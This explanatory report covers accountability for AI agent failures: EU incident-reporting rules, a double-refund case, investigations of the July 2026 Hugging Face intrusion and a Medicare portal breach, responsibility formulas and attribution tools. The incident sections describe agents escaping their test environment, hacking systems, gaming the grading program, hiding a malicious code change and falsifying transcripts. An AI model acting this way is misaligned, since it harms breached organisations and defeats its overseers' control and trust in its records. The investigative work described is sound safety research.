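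It is less clear which incidents a provider must report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Incidents that expose a dangerous tendency without causing one of the harms listed in the Act are the most likely to go unreported, although investigators could learn a lot from them.

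The Commission has tried to make reporting less threatening. Filing a report on a general-purpose model isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection is weaker than aviation's because it doesn't by itself stop someone from using the report's contents in court. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code also requires providers to assign responsibility for risks within the company and promote a healthy risk culture.

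### Reviewing the double refunds

The company in the double-refund case probably wouldn't have to report anything under either article, so any investigation would be voluntary. It doesn't provide a general-purpose model, its refund agent is probably not high-risk, and €48,000 in overpayments is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

Nothing known so far suggests that anyone was reckless. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, proposed asking whether someone else with similar training would have made the same mistake in the same situation. Here, two people missed the same fault, which suggests that it was hard to see. But the engineer may have relied on the contractor's review, so the two misses aren't fully independent.

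The company's interests also conflict, because it wants the contractor to speak freely but may want to use what she says to claim money from the consultancy. The two companies could agree before the work starts that neither will use statements to a review in a claim, though both could still use logs and contracts as evidence. The company would give up some evidence, so it might exclude very large losses from the agreement.

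The review might then produce a list of actions like this one:

| What the review found | Change | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent wrote its own retry | Instruct the orchestrator to give all payment errors to one sub-agent | Engineer who maintains the agents' setup |
| The payment tool accepted a second full refund | Make the tool reject refunds above the price paid | Owner of the payment system |
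| The engineer didn't see both retries together | Show all payment changes on one approval screen | Owner of the release process |
| Nobody noticed for six weeks | Compare refunds with prices every night | Head of finance |

Unlike the refund cap, the new instruction depends on how the agents behave. It needs a fresh test because the vendor has updated the model since the original work. The owner of the payment system could test both by withholding the confirmation for a trial refund and checking that the test customer still receives the money only once.

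## What could investigators recover after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

The assessment OpenAI agreed to is the largest public test so far of how well outsiders can trace what a group of AI agents did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their isolated test environment and began cooperating through an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, so investigators had no planned delegation chain to follow.

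*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how investigators reconstructed the events. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They used the copy to piece together more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted.

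### Which agent wrote which message?

At first the investigators had only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To learn how much was missing, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

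For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had touched the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then traced another random sample of 100 messages.

| What they found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent and the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| The likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| No agent | 1 |

Some of the missing actions happened after a transcript broke off. Others were lost in resets, which returned an agent's computer and memory to an earlier state. One agent later found messages it had posted before a reset, and its reasoning shows that it did not remember posting them.

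A separate estimate suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity. From the two results, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The sample was small, so the true share of messages they could trace to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The sample also came only from the main board, so it missed any messages the agents exchanged elsewhere, though other checks suggested there were few of these.

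This is still much better evidence than the surveys in which companies gave opinions about their own tracing. The first sample also exposed a gap that nobody could have found by reading the 285 transcripts. A company could run the same test on its own logs by picking random actions and trying to find who or what performed them.

Names were less reliable than transcripts because the agents chose their own. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A name usually belonged to one agent, but one agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. At least 19 agents then began to use digital signatures. A signature could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not who had started the agent that signed them or why.

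### When did each action happen?

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They found the steps where an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the other steps evenly between them. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 200, they would estimate 14:05 for step 150.

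To check the method, they hid the known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tended to cluster, and a time is easy to estimate when there are known times shortly before and after it. Errors could reach hours near the start or end of a transcript. But OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates among them were accurate to within a few minutes.

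This is accurate enough to order the main events of a four-day incident. It would be risky evidence in a dispute about whether an agent had read a particular warning before it acted, because an error of a few minutes could change the answer.

### Who told whom to do what?

These agents handed off work in ordinary messages without parent IDs, so the investigators had to match each message to the agents that read it and acted on it.

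One agent was an important coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

Receiving an assignment is also weak evidence of why an agent acted. The coordinator mostly organised attempts to trick the program that marked the test, and it was not a main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of work, while 97 showed interest in how the marking program worked. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the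 gap is large enough to suggest that many agents would have joined without an order.

The investigators inferred some steps in the chain of events from a single remark. For example, one agent found working Hugging Face logins, probably because another agent had asked it to look. The evidence was a line in the first agent's reasoning about needing to report to the other. The investigators could not check this inference because they had already left OpenAI when they added the episode to their report.

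Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, which told agents to solve each problem in one approved way. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge whether clearer instructions might have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

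### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). They left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

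The analysis agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, assigned to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change, which is reasoning that would let a group of agents authorise its own misconduct.

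GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, and a hash chain would not have caught these falsifications.

Wijk and colleagues are therefore less confident in their findings than they would be for an incident that people could examine by hand. They also say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help. A smaller company may not face this trade-off, since one person can read the full transcripts of an orchestrator and two sub-agents.

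### What OpenAI controlled

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model. This may have been a sensible way to contain it, but it meant that neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could rerun the model to see how often it behaved the same way.

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, most of them about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May and got further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the inquiry covered only part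 of what happened.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than a hundred.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and publish, and it can decide whether to invite them back. Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent.

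Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and they took no payment beyond the free computing. According to their report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where the text says so. They also praise OpenAI for supplying more data when asked.

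The extra data made a large difference, but getting it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a fuller set of transcripts and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option. It offered the fuller set only after the second visit, when both sides had found that most of the activity was missing. If OpenAI had refused, the public report would have been based on about 30% of the evidence.

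The findings about what the agents did are fairly trustworthy for the period they cover, because the investigators measured and published the gaps in their findings. They are much less useful for judging OpenAI's staff, because the inquiry did not cover the staff's response to the incident.

### What people at OpenAI had noticed

Most public information about the staff comes from a technical report that OpenAI published the same day, 26 August. It describes several occasions when people saw part of the problem.

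| Date | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared system, and repaired it; the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
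| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to investigate the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The responders in June had linked the suspicious activity to a message board, but a week later this had not reached the leaders who needed to know. This looks more like the problem of many hands than a responsibility gap, because although the agents' behaviour surprised everyone, people had seen warnings and could have stopped the test.

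OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for an internal software store, and agents used it to build the first message board. Because the login was shared, it was not enough on its own to identify which agent had posted a message.

OpenAI's account refers to people only by function, such as "an internal team". It omits whether the team in May warned anyone and what the on-call staff knew when they let the test continue. Leaving out names is reasonable in a blameless review, but those two facts matter even if nobody deserves punishment. If the on-call staff had never heard about what happened in May, the failure was mainly one of communication, but if they had, their decision would need more explanation.

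The planned changes suggest that unclear authority was part of the problem. OpenAI will specify which teams must join a response and who can decide to pause or end a test. Staff who receive an urgent alert are also expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The on-call staff in June apparently needed a good reason to stop the test, but under this rule pausing would have been the default.

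State authorities may find out more about the people involved because they can subpoena a company's internal messages, which Wijk and colleagues had no power to demand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week the reports came out. According to The Next Web, 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents.

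### A breach that took weeks to notice

An investigation can't begin until somebody notices a problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier agent runs and found another intrusion that it had missed in June.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this case from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had told an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

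| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

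Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response when the government made the breach public later that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

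An earlier email would have saved up to four weeks, but more than half of the delay came before OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. The team found the breach by searching through billions of past test and training runs, which it could do only because OpenAI still had the records. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone more than three weeks before the team documented the breach.

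## Can each member's share in a failure be calculated?

Once investigators know what each team member did, the company may want to calculate each member's share of the failure, for instance to divide a loss. Several formulas can do this by measuring how much difference each member made, but someone first has to decide whose conduct counts and what would have happened otherwise.

### The but-for test

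Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a person's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the double-refund case, no customer would have received two refunds if the engineer had refused the release, so the engineer's approval was a cause. The contractor's review was a cause for the same reason.

If one sub-agent had written a correct retry, the other's faulty retry would still have caused double refunds. Taken literally, the test implies that neither fault caused the harm, even though correct code from both sub-agents would have prevented it.

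Under the NESS test, all four mistakes here are causes, as both holes in the sinking boat were. But the test only shows whether each mistake was a cause, so it doesn't rank them.

### Degree of responsibility

In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed grading causes by how close each one came to deciding the outcome. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this member's conduct alone decided whether the harm happened. Then

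degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Suppose a committee passes a motion by 6 votes to 5. Any one of the six could have defeated it by switching, without anyone else changing their vote, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote was 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. Someone who could not have made a difference under any such changes has a degree of 0.

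In the double-refund case, the contractor and the engineer could each have prevented the harm without any other change, so both have a degree of 1. Either sub-agent's fault would matter only if the other sub-agent had written a correct retry. That is one change, so each has a degree of 1/2.

The four degrees add up to 3, so they can't serve as percentages of the loss. A degree of 1 means a member could have prevented the whole harm, and several members can be in that position at once.

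### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 that does produce shares. Economists use it to divide the gains from cooperation, but it can also divide a loss. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and record how much the outcome changes when each one joins. A member's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of joining:

share of member *i* = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(earlier members and *i*) − *v*(earlier members)]

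Here *n* is the number of members and *n*! is the number of possible orders. The value *v* is 1 if the mistakes of the members who have joined are enough to cause the failure, and 0 otherwise. Members who haven't joined yet count as having done their jobs properly.

A and B are the two sub-agents' faults, C is the contractor's missed check, and E is the engineer's missed check. These four mistakes can be added one at a time in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The failure happens as soon as C, E and at least one of A and B are present, so in each order exactly one mistake triggers it.

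| Mistake | Orders in which it completes the failure | Number | Share | Part of €48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CEAB, ECAB | 2 | 1/12 | €4,000 |
| B | CEBA, ECBA | 2 | 1/12 | €4,000 |
| C | EACB, AECB, EBCA, BECA, and all six orders that end in C | 10 | 5/12 | €20,000 |
| E | CAEB, ACEB, CBEA, BCEA, and all six orders that end in E | 10 | 5/12 | €20,000 |

A sub-agent's share is small because its fault completes the failure only when both missed checks have already been added and the other fault has not. A missed check completes the failure much more often because the failure cannot happen without it.

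### Making a difference and being at fault

The formula assigns five-sixths of the loss to the two people who missed the fault and one-sixth to the agents that wrote it. These shares correctly measure how much difference each one made, but they would be a poor measure of blame, because the engineer's share is 5/12 whether the engineer ignored a clear warning or had five minutes and no warning. A court dividing a loss between two companies can take such facts into account.

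Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over all the situations she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose that after the contractor's review, the engineer thought there was a 2% chance that the code contained a fault she could stop by refusing the release. Her degree of blame would be 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. An overconfident engineer would get a lower score, so an investigator might prefer to use the estimate a careful engineer would have made.

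Shapley shares also depend on who is counted as a contributor. The refund rule would not have existed without the manager's request, nor the sub-agents without the orchestrator's work. If the manager and the orchestrator are both counted as necessary contributors, the shares change as follows.

| Who is on the list | Each sub-agent | Contractor and engineer, each | Orchestrator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
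| Sub-agents and checkers | 1/12 (€4,000) | 5/12 (€20,000) | – | – |
| Orchestrator added | 1/20 (€2,400) | 3/10 (€14,400) | 3/10 (€14,400) | – |
| Orchestrator and manager added | 1/30 (€1,600) | 7/30 (€11,200) | 7/30 (€11,200) | 7/30 (€11,200) |

Adding the manager reduces the engineer's share by €3,200, although the manager made an ordinary request and the engineer's conduct is the same. Degrees of responsibility are more stable here, since the original four keep theirs and the orchestrator and the manager each get a degree of 1.

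The orchestrator's share depends on which part of its conduct the investigator examines. The harm required the orchestrator to start the sub-agents, but it might still have happened if the orchestrator had told them about each other's work, because a single faulty retry was enough to pay a customer twice. If the investigator counts only the failure to tell them, the orchestrator's share is zero.

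The shares also depend on how members are grouped. A company might treat the two sub-agents as one member because they ran on the same model. There would then be three necessary contributors with a third each, and the sub-agents' combined share would rise from €8,000 to €16,000. The calculation doesn't determine which grouping is right, so a vendor could argue for listing its agents separately and the consultancy could argue for listing them together.

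### Starting from who had the task

One way to limit the list is to include only members who were given the task that failed. In *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021) hold a team accountable for an unfinished task if it was given the task and could at some point have completed it, but did not. If a smaller group within the team also meets these conditions, only the smaller group is accountable.

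Their example is a vaccination project that needs six units of vaccine. Three carriers can deliver five, three and two units. The project assigns the delivery to a team of the first and second carriers, and to a backup team of the first and third. If the vaccine doesn't arrive, both teams are accountable, so each takes half of the responsibility and divides it equally between its members. The first carrier is in both teams, so it gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each.

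These are also Shapley values, but the rule finds them without going through every order, so it stays fast when the team is large. Under this rule, people are also not accountable for tasks they were never assigned. If the vaccine never arrived, and the project would have assigned the injections only once it did, the people who were going to give them are not accountable for patients who missed out.

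Under this approach, the manager in the double-refund case has no share in the missed check, because checking the code was not the manager's task. If the contractor and the engineer were both supposed to find payment faults, each would have half. If the engineer only had to confirm that a review had taken place, the contractor would have all of it. The result depends on what the sign-off meant, which many companies don't record.

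The method also assumes members have perfect information, so an engineer who couldn't see both retries on the approval screen would still count as able to stop the release. Yazdanpanah and colleagues present their measure as a possible starting point for deciding liability, which would also require legal rules.

### Adding duties and evidence

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine a causal calculation with a check of each member's duties. Their system, designed mainly for groups of robots and AI agents, works in five steps:

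1. Each member signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals these in a record that reveals tampering.
2. After an accident, the software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
3. It grades the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula. A required action that nobody took, such as a missing order to stop, can be a cause too.
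4. It reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the harm becomes less likely.
5. It checks whether each member broke a duty that the organisation had registered beforehand.

A member is culpable only if it broke a duty and contributed to the harm. In the double-refund case, the engineer would have a degree of 1 but would be culpable only if a registered duty had required the engineer to do more. A reviewer who skipped a test that wouldn't have found the fault would have broken a duty without contributing to the harm.

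Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of AI agents solving school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined the answers and one that verified them. They inserted faults and scored several methods by the total gap between the degrees of responsibility each reported and the correct ones, so lower is better. A language model that read the log and named a culprit scored 0.589, Shapley values scored 0.223, and the version of Audita that didn't need the correct answers scored 0.159.

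The comparison favours Audita, because the "correct" degrees came from the same formula and duties that it uses. Shapley values measure something different, so some of their error is a difference in definition. They came closer to the "correct" degrees than Audita did when the agents ran on the weakest of three models.

A more informative test used 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". A company that asks a chatbot who was to blame for an outage is likely to get a name even if nobody was at fault.

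Dishonest members can also manipulate causal scores. In 600 simulated incidents, a dishonest member arranged its behaviour so that an innocent colleague became a genuine cause of the harm. It might, for example, misbehave only after receiving a message from that colleague. The colleague's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in every incident, but Audita never found the colleague culpable, because the colleague had broken no duty.

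The result therefore depends heavily on the duties, which people have to write. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in about 70% of cases. They describe the output as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, and leave it to those bodies to divide legal liability.

Audita can include human supervisors as members, but its strongest guarantees require events that the software can replay exactly. The engineer's evening can't be replayed this way because nobody can recreate the same memory and tiredness. For AI models that run on a supplier's servers, the replay gives only a statistical estimate. The analysis also leaves out unrecorded messages, such as conversations in office corridors. The calculation time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause, from about a second for 8 to about a minute for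 14. All the numerical tests used simulations or experimental teams of agents, so they don't show how the system would perform after a real accident.

### Software that names a culprit

Most research on automating this work has the simpler aim of identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. In this approach, called automated failure attribution, software reads the log of the failed run. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which an error is decisive if correcting it and letting the later steps adjust would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors meet this test, the earliest one counts.

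One example shows why this is difficult. A team of agents had to find which US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The software has to find the agent that misread the result and ignore any that only repeated the mistake.

The usual starting point is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Du and Chen report that the best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. The teams are small, so even a random guess would often name the right agent. In the 121 runs that *POIROT* (2026) uses, which have two to four agents each, it would do so about 36% of the time.

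Newer tools do better on the same runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows the handovers between agents backwards from the final result and shows the model mainly the steps that contributed to that result. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, it named the right agent in 69.6% of runs and the right step in 46.2%, or 46.7% with another model. The tool had the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have.

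Much of the improvement may come from better models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked Claude Opus 5 to find the error. The model named the right step in 51% of short runs and 36% of long ones, compared with 52% and 33% for Luo and colleagues' tool with Sonnet 5.5. Zheng and colleagues' percentages seem to come from only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the differences mean little.

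Other benchmarks contain different kinds of failure. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores on it. TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), contains failures that arose naturally, and *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares many tools on it. LongRCA contains much longer runs. The table gives the best results in these comparisons, and the agent and step figures can come from different tools.

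| Benchmark | Failures | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural errors, mostly short runs | 69.6% | 46.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | One inserted error per run | 85.1% | 88.5% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural errors | 70.8% | 38.4% | Su and colleagues |
| LongRCA | Runs averaging 156 steps | 54.2% | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |

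The scores on inserted errors are probably misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program that scored each step using only the words in that step. On two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

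Models trained on those runs had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. They scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Duan and colleagues' tool also works from the wording of individual steps. On the natural errors in TraceElephant, it found the right step only 27% of the time. Scores on natural errors are a better guide for a real investigation.

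Even those scores depend on labels that name one agent and one step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines several views of which steps caused a failure. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the runs in Who&When, an agent with a duty to verify or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error, and the label named a different agent as responsible. A tool trained on such labels may overlook missed checks.

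### When members change or are human

The benchmarks provide little evidence about teams whose members join or leave partway through a task. Some runs in Who&When use a different team for each task, but that isn't the same as replacing an agent during a task. Luo and colleagues say their method still needs testing on other ways of organising a team.

The closest evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, who tested their tool on agent frameworks (the software that organises a team of agents) that it had not seen in training. The tool's average accuracy in finding the step fell from 88.5% to 55.0%. When they counted every run equally, it found the step 49.0% of the time, while a rule that always blamed the last step was right 49.4% of the time. A company that assembles a new kind of team for each job should therefore test a tool on failures from its own teams before trusting it.

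Changing members also make it harder to identify which agent took the faulty step. Guo and colleagues' tool finds the step and then attributes the failure to the agent listed in the log as its author, but that entry may be empty. If several agents share a login, or a new instance has taken an old one's name, the tool could find the right step and still identify the wrong agent. Checking how each agent used the information it received improved the tool's accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, which suggests that good handover records would help software as well as human investigators.

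There is even less evidence about people. The benchmarks contain the work of AI agents, so they don't show whether a tool can judge an employee's review fairly. A log may contain an agent's full conversation but only one line for a human approval, so software that looks for errors in text will find much more to criticise in the agent's part. The experiments on blame showed that people, however, tend to hold the human more responsible. Combining the software's judgements with people's would not necessarily cancel out either bias.

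A company can get more reliable answers by testing causes separately. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that replays failures where possible, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time. If the system can't isolate one cause, it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown". In the double-refund case, the company could replay the payment software with one retry corrected, then the other, then both. Only the last replay would stop the double refunds. The payment code runs without the AI model that wrote it, so this test would still work after the vendor's update in week two.

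A tool that reads only the agents' logs would probably name one of the two sub-agents. That answer would be wrong under the usual definition, because correcting either retry alone would still have left customers with double refunds. The contractor's review meets the definition, but as a human step, it might not appear in those logs.

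## Would permanent accountability records solve the problem?

The agents' logs might not include the contractor's review, and they might no longer exist after 30 days. Several researchers therefore propose persistent accountability records, which are tied to the lasting identity of a person, an agent or an owner and are kept after the team disbands.

Permanent accountability records would solve part of the problem. They preserve evidence that temporary teams tend to lose, and some specify in advance who pays. But they can't show whether an engineer acted reasonably, and they create risks for the people whose work they describe.

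The proposals differ in what they make last.

| What lasts | Who issues the record | Who keeps it | Who reads it | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: which agent instance this was | The company that runs the agent | The same company, or a registry | Services the agent contacts, investigators | The issuer |
| Authority: who let it act, and within what limits | The user, through a login provider | The provider and the services that receive the permission | Any service the agent asks to do something | The user can withdraw the permission, but not change what it used to allow |
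| History: what it did, and how well | The software that runs the agent; clients, for ratings | The operator or a shared ledger | Future clients, auditors, courts | Whoever made the entry, by adding a correction |
| Liability: who pays if it goes wrong | The companies involved, by contract | Those companies and their insurers | The same companies, and courts | The companies by agreement, or a court |

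### Names for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every agent instance an ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number. The ID has one part for the system and one for the instance, so "refunds-7:0412" might mean instance 412 of version 7. If the company running the agent changes the underlying model, the system part changes. A conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original.

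The ID would also link to a description of the system, its past incidents, and the agents that started it or that it started. Suppose someone tells an agent to make scam calls, and it starts sub-agents at several AI companies. If the telephone company stores each caller's ID, police could follow the IDs to those companies, then to the agent that started the calls, and finally to its user. Chan and colleagues admit that internet addresses might lead police to the same person, so IDs may only make the investigation faster.

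An ID is good evidence only if nobody altered it, the company it names issued it, and it belongs to the agent that presented it. Encryption and digital signatures help establish all three, but a stolen ID could still lead police to an innocent user. A user can also break the link between two agents by copying one agent's instructions into a new session by hand.

A model fingerprint can't replace an instance ID. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a fingerprint can be used to group all the agents running on the same release, but not to distinguish between them. The two sub-agents that wrote the refund code would probably have had the same fingerprint.

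An ID for a closed instance also does little for a customer who wants her money back. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore propose linking each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it when someone had legal grounds to ask.

Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should be a public registry of agents. A registry would have to check what it lists, which commercial certifiers have sometimes failed to do. TRUSTe, for example, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study they cite found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

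### Permission that outsiders can check

An agent's name doesn't show what it had permission to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for users to give agents limited authority that other companies can verify. It extends OpenID Connect, a system that lets people use one account to log in to many websites, and works in four steps:

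1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google. The provider issues a signed token, a small digital file that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can include a unique ID and a description of its limitations. An AI vendor could do this automatically when it creates the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and specifies what the agent can do, when the permission expires and how she can withdraw it.
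4. Before a service acts on the agent's request, it checks that all three tokens are valid and belong together.

In the Davos sponsorship case, the organisers could judge only from appearances whether Sebastian Heyneman's agent had authority to spend 24,000 Swiss francs. If the agent had carried a delegation token with a spending limit of, say, 500 francs, they could have checked the limit before accepting. South and colleagues expect such checks to make disputes about apparent authority less common.

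They also see support for this in US law on electronic transactions. If two parties agree on a security check and one skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error the check would have caught. Two companies could agree to treat verifying delegation tokens as such a check.

The limits have to be precise enough for software to enforce. "Don't touch sensitive files" is too vague, so South and colleagues would have an AI model translate the user's instructions into exact limits on folders, databases and tools, which the user reviews. When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent would reply with its interpretation of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a table, for the user or the first agent to approve. This would catch some misunderstandings early.

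Longer chains need further rules. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to check every link in the chain, and, as in SARC, no agent could pass on more permission than it had. A service could also refuse chains above a certain length.

Under this approach, users may have to log in separately for each service, and the identity provider could learn which services their agents use. Agents could instead carry credentials that they show directly to a service, revealing only the information the service needs. This gives users more privacy, but the tools for renewing and withdrawing such credentials are less mature.

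### A record of past work

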